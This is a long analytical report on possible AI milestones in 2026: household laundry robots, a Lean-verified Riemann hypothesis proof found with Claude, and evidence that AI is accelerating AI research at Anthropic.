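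He expected robots to win some bronze medals within a month or two, and the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He estimated 3 to 10 years for one of the hardest, hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out. But in December 2025, about three months later, Physical Intelligence published videos of robots doing most of the tasks. It had fine-tuned its existing model, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them.

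Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company's own account shows ten, plus an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, which the company doesn't count because the rules forbid tools. Its robot also picked up the key from a table, although Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand. IHMC Robotics had already won the easiest door task, and a robot made by Sunday rolled up a pair of socks. When Holson set a harder second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, only three of the original tasks and the stricter version of the key task remained unclaimed.

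The robots' average success rate was 52%. At that rate, a robot has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, so a company can soon film a success, but a household would see the robot fail nearly half the time. The medals therefore show that these tasks are possible with present hardware, which Holson had doubted, but not that a robot can do them reliably.

These results are better evidence for the training method. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data before. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model. Earlier training on handling a wide range of objects evidently helped with tasks the company had not chosen.

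Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He did not shorten the estimate further because a robot that works in a video may fail when the sock, table or lighting is different. Each step toward handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. He also mentions that Waymo had driverless cars on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

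### Laundry in unfamiliar homes

Seven months after those videos, Sunday reported a result that addressed Holson's concern directly. According to Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), Memo folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it had not seen. Sunday trained the model without data from those homes or their clothes and did not change it during the test. The clothes started out crumpled in baskets, on beds or on the floor, and ranged from size XXS to 8XL.

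An attempt, including any retries, counted as a success if the robot folded the garment and added it to the stack without human help. The median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds. Reviewers also rated each fold out of five stars, removing one for each type of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. The average rating was 4.72.

The test left out socks, underwear and bras, which people usually pair or sort rather than fold. Memo did worst on blouses (1 failure in 19) and leggings (2 in 54). Sunday chose the homes and graded the results itself, but it fixed the scoring rules beforehand, had a second person check every grade and published the videos. Humanoid.guide calls this "self-graded homework" but adds that hardly any other company in the industry discloses as much.

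One of Sunday's experiments shows why transfer is so easy to overestimate. The company gave several versions of the model the same final training on laundry but different amounts of earlier training on human movements. It then tested them in settings like those in the final training and in new ones, with 50 trials behind each figure:

| Share of the earlier training data | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
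|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

In familiar settings, the model with no earlier training looked almost as good as the best one. A visitor who watched it fold shirts in Sunday's laboratory might not have guessed that it would fail six times out of seven elsewhere. The last row is less precise than it looks, because a robot that fails 3% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of completing 50 trials without a failure.

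In the fall, Sunday put Memo into customers' homes. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports the company's figures for 20 households that Sunday chose from a waiting list. Over several weeks, Memo folded laundry 121 times and handled 1,860 items. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, and no hardware failed. Sunday had planned to select 50 households, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

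If each item took as long as the July average of 2 minutes 19 seconds, the robots worked for about 72 hours, and remote operators controlled them for less than nine minutes of that. The average intervention lasted just under three minutes, so operators may have stepped in only about three times in 121 sessions. This is impressive, but the share of time without remote control doesn't measure how often the robots succeeded, because a badly folded sweater adds nothing to the operators' time if the family refolds it.

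By Epoch's definitions, laundry has moved from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment". Robots now fold ordinary clothes in people's homes, but only in very few, and the manufacturer monitors them closely.

### The other five chores since February

Progress on the other chores is harder to measure because companies have mostly announced products and skills rather than success rates. Tidying will probably be the next to reach the pilot stage. Weave Robotics began taking orders in July for Isaac 1, a robot for sorting laundry, making beds and tidying rooms, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) described a San Francisco company betting on humanoid robots to provide a home cleaning service. Regular work in customers' homes would put tidying at the pilot stage too, but orders and business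 plans don't show that robots can do it.

The evidence on kitchens has changed less. Sunday's previous model had already cleared tables and loaded dishwashers in unfamiliar Airbnb homes, and Epoch took the company's dishwashing into account in February. To change the verdict, a robot would have to do the dishes, put things away and wipe the surfaces in one go. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports that the maker of a robot named Taku says it can chop vegetables, which people did in some of the cooking demonstrations Epoch reviewed. But chopping does not bring a robot much closer to learning a new recipe, which was Epoch's hardest requirement.

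Companies seem less interested in robots that take out the trash or care for plants. In July, Sunday said its model was also learning to vacuum, put away toys, fasten zippers, turn pants inside out and make coffee, but it didn't list either chore. Sunday had not yet tested any of the listed skills the way it tested laundry. In his second round, Holson made taking out the trash a silver-medal task, with a door, steps and a gate on the way to the curb. Epoch's February assessments of both chores are still a reasonable guide.

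### How 99% and 12% can both be true

Three months before Sunday's announcement, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported that robots failed at about 88% of household tasks. The figure came from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The best team had fully completed only 12.4% of the tasks on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities. That result dates from April 2026 at the latest, so the current record may be higher.

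The two results measure different things. Sunday spent months preparing for one chore and tested it on a real robot of its own design. BEHAVIOR-1K covers a wide range of activities in simulation and gives full credit only for finishing the whole activity. This standard is hard to meet on long tasks. If a chore had 20 steps and a robot succeeded at each 90% of the time, it would finish the chore only about 12% of the time.

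Simulation, by contrast, can make robots look better than they are. Ticong reports that the best method scored 89.4% on RLBench, an older benchmark with short, tidy tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often train and test models in the same simulated surroundings, so the models learn the simulator's quirks and scores soon approach 100%.

To avoid this, they tested only models trained on real robot data, on 120 simulated tasks such as putting fruit on a plate. The best one, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded 28% of the time overall and 13.5% on the most complex tasks. Yang and colleagues found that their scores correlated with results on real robots, so the low figure isn't just a product of the simulation. Epoch's main evidence for tidying came from another version of the same model. A model can therefore make beds in a stranger's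 house and still fail most of the time when somebody else chooses the tasks.

People find robots' uneven abilities hard to judge because a person who has one skill usually has related ones. Someone who can fold a shirt neatly, for example, can also put an orange on a plate. After a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said in Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human".

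Sunday's figure is more useful to a household that wants its laundry folded, but BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboLab are more informative about whether robots could soon take over housework in general, though they mostly test models without the months of preparation that a company would put into a product. More tests by outsiders would help, but they are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that every trial needs either a large simulation or a physical robot, and that someone has to reset a real room afterwards.

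### What a 1% failure rate means at home

A success rate of 95% sounds close to one of 99.1%, but the difference is large for anyone with a full laundry basket. If a robot succeeds with each garment with probability p, and its failures are independent, it folds n garments without a failure with probability pⁿ. For a load of 20:

| Success per garment | Chance of a faultless load | Average number of garments per failure |
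|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% | 4 |
| 95% | 36% | 20 |
| 99.1% | 83% | 111 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1,000 |

At the 95% success rate that Physical Intelligence reported for T-shirts and shorts, a household can expect one failure per load of 20 garments. At Sunday's rate of 99.1%, it can expect one every five or six loads. For 99% of loads to be faultless, the robot would need to succeed with 99.95% of garments.

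Real failures are probably not independent. A robot that has trouble with leggings will have trouble with every pair, so a family of runners may see failures every week while other families see none. When failures cluster like this, more loads are faultless than the table shows, but the remaining loads have several failures each. An average across many homes can then hide a few where the robot is hardly worth having.

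Speed matters much less, because nobody has to watch the robot work. At Sunday's average pace, folding 20 garments takes about 46 minutes. That is far longer than most people would need, but a family that comes home to folded laundry won't care, even if it took two hours. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot working while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person without losing its value.

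Slowness is tolerable only if the robot is reliable enough for its owner to leave. A robot that gets stuck once per load of laundry, at an unpredictable moment, either stops until someone comes home or needs someone nearby for 46 minutes. It may then take up more of a person's time than folding the clothes by hand.

The harm a failure can do also varies from chore to chore. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), which summarizes a report by Business Insider, quotes the roboticist Ayanna Howard as saying that a dropped garment is usually undamaged. This helps explain why so many companies start with laundry. Laundry also lets the robot stay in one place while a person brings the clothes, away from most of the hazards that pets and children create. But a dropped wine glass can shatter, and a pan left on the stove could burn the house down, so a success rate of 99.1% might be good enough for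 shirts and unacceptable for cooking. On a benchmark that adds dangers such as fire, chemicals and electricity, the best model completed only 64% of tasks safely, according to Ticong.

### Remote help, prices and sales

When a robot gets stuck, the company's own staff can take control of it, so that customers don't have to do most of the rescues themselves. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot Weave and Physical Intelligence had folding laundry at a commercial cleaner's in February 2026 ran by itself 92% of the time. One operator could in principle look after about 12 such robots, if they never needed help at the same time. At the 99.8% that the company Sunday reported in the fall, one operator could look after 500. Remote help is therefore a major expense at 92% and a minor one at 99.8%.

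Remote operation also means that a stranger may look around the house through the robot's cameras. 1X, which makes the humanoid NEO, relies heavily on remote operation. According to Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation*, 1X trains its model partly on sessions in which people control the robot, and has been hiring people to operate robots in customers' homes. A buyer who watches NEO tidy a room may therefore be watching a person's work. Rivière and Denain found that a person was probably controlling NEO in a demonstration where it watered plants.

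Some households can already afford a housework robot. Isaac 1 costs $7,999, or $449 a month, and NEO costs $20,000. Memo has no retail price yet, but each hand-built unit costs Sunday about $20,000, according to humanoid.guide. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly visit from a cleaner at the American average of $175. They think a robot that did both laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at that price. For laundry, the 90% would have to apply to whole loads. A robot that succeeded with 90% of garments would finish only 12% of loads without a failure. To finish 90% of loads, it would need to succeed with about 99.5% of garments.

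Companies have sold very few such robots so far. In August, 凤凰网科技 reported that Weave and 1X expected to start deliveries before the end of the year. Earlier companies failed at this stage. The Japanese maker of Laundroid, a $16,000 folding machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate showed its machine at trade fairs for years without delivering one. Both machines could only fold, and few families would pay thousands of dollars for that. A robot like Memo has a better chance because its arms and wheels can also be useful for other work.

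The most important open question about Sunday's result is whether its robot, Memo, can learn other chores from little new data. The company says that mastering one chore makes the next easier. As evidence, it trained four copies of its model, each on a single demonstration of a different way to fold, and each copy then managed its new fold on a garment it had not practiced with. One demonstration is remarkably little data, but all four tests involved folding clothes, which the model already did well. They therefore show transfer to new techniques and garments rather than to new chores. Memo's skill could remain limited to laundry, as Deep Blue's was to chess. Sunday would have much stronger evidence if it taught the same model to empty a dishwasher with a few hours of new data, and then reported how often it succeeded in homes that were not in its training data.

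## Proofs of famous conjectures

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI reaching a famous milestone, because a proof has to be right only once and a computer can check whether it is. A laundry robot, by contrast, has to succeed again with every new shirt. How much reaching the mathematical milestone matters is still an open question.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and no open problem in mathematics was more famous. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

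ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

The zeros matter because they control how regularly prime numbers occur. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the standard estimate, it implies that for every x from 2,657 upward

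|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

There are about 2.2 quintillion primes below 10²⁰, and by this formula the estimate is off by less than 19 billion, about one part in 120 million.

### Who did what

The proof took about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It started from an idea in a batch of results that OpenAI had just released. Alpöge chose the approach: he set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. Of the work that followed, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

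One of his examples involves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are built from polynomials instead of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved that version long ago. One of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on zeros that count several times, and a counterpart among the whole numbers is hard to find. Claude proposed a long chain of operations, each imitating one extra count, and worked out how long the chain had to be.

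The proof is not evidence that Claude could have produced it alone. By August, Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and it failed, though it found a new partial result about the zeta function. Comparing that attempt with the proof doesn't isolate Alpöge's contribution, because Anthropic may have had a stronger model by the fall.

OpenAI's October results needed far less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of them came from a single prompt each, whereas Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

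### What the computer checked

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. He did not publish a conventional paper, since the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A small program in Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps, and the check fails if there is a gap, even one that a referee might overlook.

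A proof can pass this check and still mislead people. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, answered all four within a day:

| What could go wrong | What the community found |
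|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't mean what mathematicians think it means | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves a different statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's and found that they matched |
| The proof exploits a bug in Lean | Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it |

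A computer can check a formal proof, but it cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. The risk of a mismatch was small for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because the statement is only one line long, as Sutherland (2026) shows in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The statement also predates the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians wrote it as part of a larger project, so nobody could have worded it to fit Claude's argument.

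Anthropic had an obvious interest in good news, having gone public the day before, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). But the proof can be checked without trusting the company. Sutherland, at MIT, ran a checker over the entire proof on a large computer, and it passed in just over three minutes. A formal proof shows that this checker cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that separate checks at the University of Waterloo also passed. These Waterloo checks covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

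On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

### Why one success is enough

A theorem needs only one valid proof, and it stays proved, so it doesn't matter whether Claude would succeed if Alpöge started again. With novels and household robots, people have to judge reliability from many attempts, because a novel that impresses one jury may bore the next, and a robot that cleans one kitchen may break the glasses in another.

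An unreliable system is also useful if its answers are easy to check. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems in October and published results on 372. By the company's count, 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. That success rate would be useless for tax returns, because clients wouldn't know which ones were right, but a mathematician can use a proof checker to discard the failed proofs.

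Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution, including the failures. Even the upper figure is only a few months of a junior researcher's pay.

Much of the October release had weaker support than the Riemann proof. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and Lance Fortnow repeats the warning in his selection from the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

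A Lean certificate also doesn't show that an English explanation of the proof is correct. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof published with it. In such a case the theorem is true, but readers of the written proof may learn something false.

The proof has established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which few mathematicians doubted, but has so far done much less to show them why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with help from three companies' AI models, but the guide still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge has said he hasn't mastered all the mathematics involved.

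### Counting the solved problems

One famous proof could be a lucky match between a problem and a method. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) looked at the whole field by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The average over those years was less than one a year, and the most in any single year was four.

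Frequent mentions are a sign of fame rather than importance, and companies looking for publicity have good reason to aim at famous problems, so the count may overstate how much faster mathematics as a whole is progressing. But fame also makes the list hard to manipulate, because many able people had failed to solve these problems, and mathematicians had chosen them long before AI could attempt them.

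djbinder found no support for another suspicion, that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a fast machine might discover by trying huge numbers of cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in the October release, though the two counts probably overlap.

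At the recent pace, the 68 problems remaining on this list of 100 would run out in about 13 months. Mathematicians can always invent more, but Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, points out that solving most possible problems, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, would teach nobody anything. He compares the situation to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. If he is right, questions worth answering will become scarce, and the number of solved problems will become a poor measure of progress.

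### What has changed for mathematicians

OpenAI's October release unsettled many mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had previously seemed to him "complete science fiction", and that mathematics as a research discipline "will have to undergo a massive transformation".

AI is also changing how mathematicians check one another's work. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day Alpöge released his proof. According to Torres, Vakil had meant to wait another year, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the manuscript. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in the proof and written to Vakil about them. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo considers the draft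 far from ready, so the problems are no surprise. But readers once had little hope of finding faults in a manuscript of that length within a day.

More proofs don't necessarily mean more progress. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagined a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics, yet the field stalls. He did not predict this, and a month later he published a more hopeful essay, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), about how institutions could deepen human understanding. If nobody can extract the ideas from a 17-million-line proof, for example, people can cite the theorem but can't use the method on the next problem.

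### What wider change would require

All this fits Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's description of narrowly transformative AI, which is AI that causes practically irreversible change in one domain. The solved problems would stay solved even if every company withdrew its models. djbinder contrasts mathematics with Go, where professionals can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become. Mathematicians who hope to be the first to prove a result lose that chance once a machine proves it.

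The wider label would require change in most of the important parts of life, and the Riemann hypothesis itself will contribute little to that. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, so anyone who could benefit from assuming it had already done so. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers whose answers are certain only if the generalized hypothesis holds. Those answers are now certain, but cryptographic software already used a randomized version of the test, with a chance of error too small to worry anyone.

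New algorithms could matter much more. The October collection includes a method of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two n-by-n matrices, the number of steps grows no faster than about n^2.25, compared with n³ for the method students learn. With 10,000 rows and columns, the formulas give a billion steps instead of a trillion. Since AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, a thousandfold reduction in steps would change the economics of the AI industry.

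However, the formulas leave out a constant factor. In earlier methods with low exponents, this factor was so large that the methods were slower than ordinary ones on any matrix a computer could hold. The evidence to look for is a program that runs faster on real hardware and that chipmakers or AI companies adopt.

In security, the most disruptive result would be a fast way to factor large numbers, since much of the encryption that protects websites and software updates relies on factoring being hard. Proof checking could also improve security, because engineers can use the same technique to prove that a program does what its specification requires. Sutherland's checker has such a proof, but engineers have rarely written them because each took years. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September, Claude translated the proof of Fermat's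 Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. If software companies began to ship browsers and operating systems with proofs that whole classes of attack can't work, mathematical AI would affect everyone who owns a computer. Somebody would still have to write the specifications and could get them wrong, which is the first danger on Buzzard's list.

Science and engineering face a different obstacle, the need for physical tests. A proof can show what follows from the equations for air flow, but engineers still have to build the wing and test it. One sign of wider change would be AI-made theory regularly leading to materials, drugs or machines that work when tested, and faster than before. Wider access to the systems would also help, since both the Riemann proof and the October results came from internal models that outside scientists could not use.

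### General reasoning or good feedback?

The proofs might also matter as a sign of what AI can do in other fields. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects powerful AI sooner, largely because of mathematics.

The proofs are evidence of broad reasoning within mathematics. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had a favorite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as they could be. Torres quotes a mathematician in Quanta who said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Unlike Deep Blue, whose skill at chess was built into its chips, Claude also writes software.

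A proof checker gives AI the same quick, reliable feedback in mathematics that tests give it in software. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the ability behind such proofs may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch's tests also suggest this. In November, the best public models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, although the models behind the proofs may be stronger.

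Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, sees cause for alarm even if the ability is not fully general. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He also notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI merely solved problems that happened to suit it.

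Both sides expect AI to do well where a computer can check the answer, so another famous proof would not settle this disagreement. A more informative test would use a mathematical task whose results a computer can't check, such as proposing new problems. Researchers could collect problems from AI models and mathematicians, hide who proposed which, and have specialists choose the ones they would spend a year on. Several years later, the researchers could see which problems had led to new ideas. If the models' problems did as well as the mathematicians', good feedback alone would be a poor explanation of the models' success.

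## AI that speeds up AI research

AI that speeds up AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, could matter before anyone outside a few companies adopts it. By contrast, a laundry robot changes nothing until families buy it, and a new theorem changes little outside mathematics until somebody finds a use for it. If each generation of models arrives sooner, the better robots, software agents and other technologies they make possible may arrive sooner too. A strong answer to the last of the eight questions, whether a system speeds up further progress, can therefore outweigh poor answers to the others.

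### The feedback argument

In the mid-1960s the mathematician Irving J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply this idea to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Better models do more of the research, which produces still better models.

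AI can make AI research more productive without causing an explosion, because improvements usually get harder to find. Suppose a company keeps its staff and computing power fixed. Each new model makes its research 40% more productive, but the next improvement of the same size takes 30% more work. Each generation then arrives a little sooner than the last, and after ten generations progress is about twice as fast. If each model adds only 20%, each generation takes longer than the last, and after ten generations progress has slowed to less than half its original pace.

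*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. It distinguishes this from automation. Even if AI could do everything AI researchers do at the same cost, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

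They avoid the better-known term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical definitions. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that some people use the term whenever models help produce better models, while others reserve it for improvement without human involvement. Two people can therefore agree about what is happening inside a company but disagree about whether it is recursive self-improvement.

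The feedback also requires only the skills useful in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think models could get rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at coding and mathematics, without getting much better at most paid work. The wider effect would then depend on whether those models discovered something of general use, such as a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples.

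### How a bottleneck limits the total

AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. If f is the share of the work that AI accelerates, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is only about 3.6 times faster. The 20 hours that AI couldn't help with grow from 20% of the work to 71%.

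| Share of work accelerated | That share 10 times faster | That share 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster, making AI another ten times faster raises the overall speed by only a third. Extending the original tenfold speedup to 95% of the work nearly doubles the overall speed. Once AI is fast, whether it can take on the remaining tasks matters more than how much faster it gets.

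The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they don't. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in the years up to 2024. A commenter on Kwa's analysis of this figure considers a case where coding takes half of the time and extra code can't replace the other half. Code output could then at most double. An eightfold rise suggests that people moved to projects that need more code, or that much of the new code is longer or less useful than the old.

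METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and outsiders can't easily check the assumption about quality.

OpenAI measures effort instead of code. Its research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As recently as June 2026, agents had contributed less effort than people. But a day an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as a day it spends finding a better training method.

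### Scarce computing power

Experiments are hard to speed up. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train models with and without it, which can occupy expensive chips for days no matter how quickly an AI agent wrote the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

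Adding computing power is expensive even for the leading companies. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to the company's spending on short-term computing.

How much a shortage of computing power limits progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Ten times as many AI researchers might learn more from each experiment by planning it better, or they might just wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. The two versions of their model produced opposite results on whether labor can replace scarce computing power.

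Some improvements also work best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms made pretraining 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. AI that tests its ideas on small models could miss some of those gains. Other improvements have a fixed limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, engineers can at most double its speed. AI that is good mainly at this kind of optimization could cause only a short burst of progress.

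### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of whether this feedback has begun at an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI but did not pay it.

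METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
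| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The scores of unreleased internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone.

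AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's own contribution to research. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, largely because of reasoning models, an earlier advance in how companies train AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the company would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

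According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of research, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the study.

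Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this algorithmic speedup. Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and experiments stay fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling its rate takes nine times as much labor. Her range therefore becomes four to nine times as much labor. She raises it to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

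This conflicts with a strict reading of the bottleneck formula. If half of the research had consisted of experiments that AI could not help with, algorithms could have improved at most twice as fast. Cotra avoids that limit by assuming that extra labor can partly replace experiments, but Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether it can. Either AI helps Anthropic learn more from each experiment, or the true acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate.

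Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her figure but only weakly confirms it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of estimating such effects. The developers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

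### The redactions

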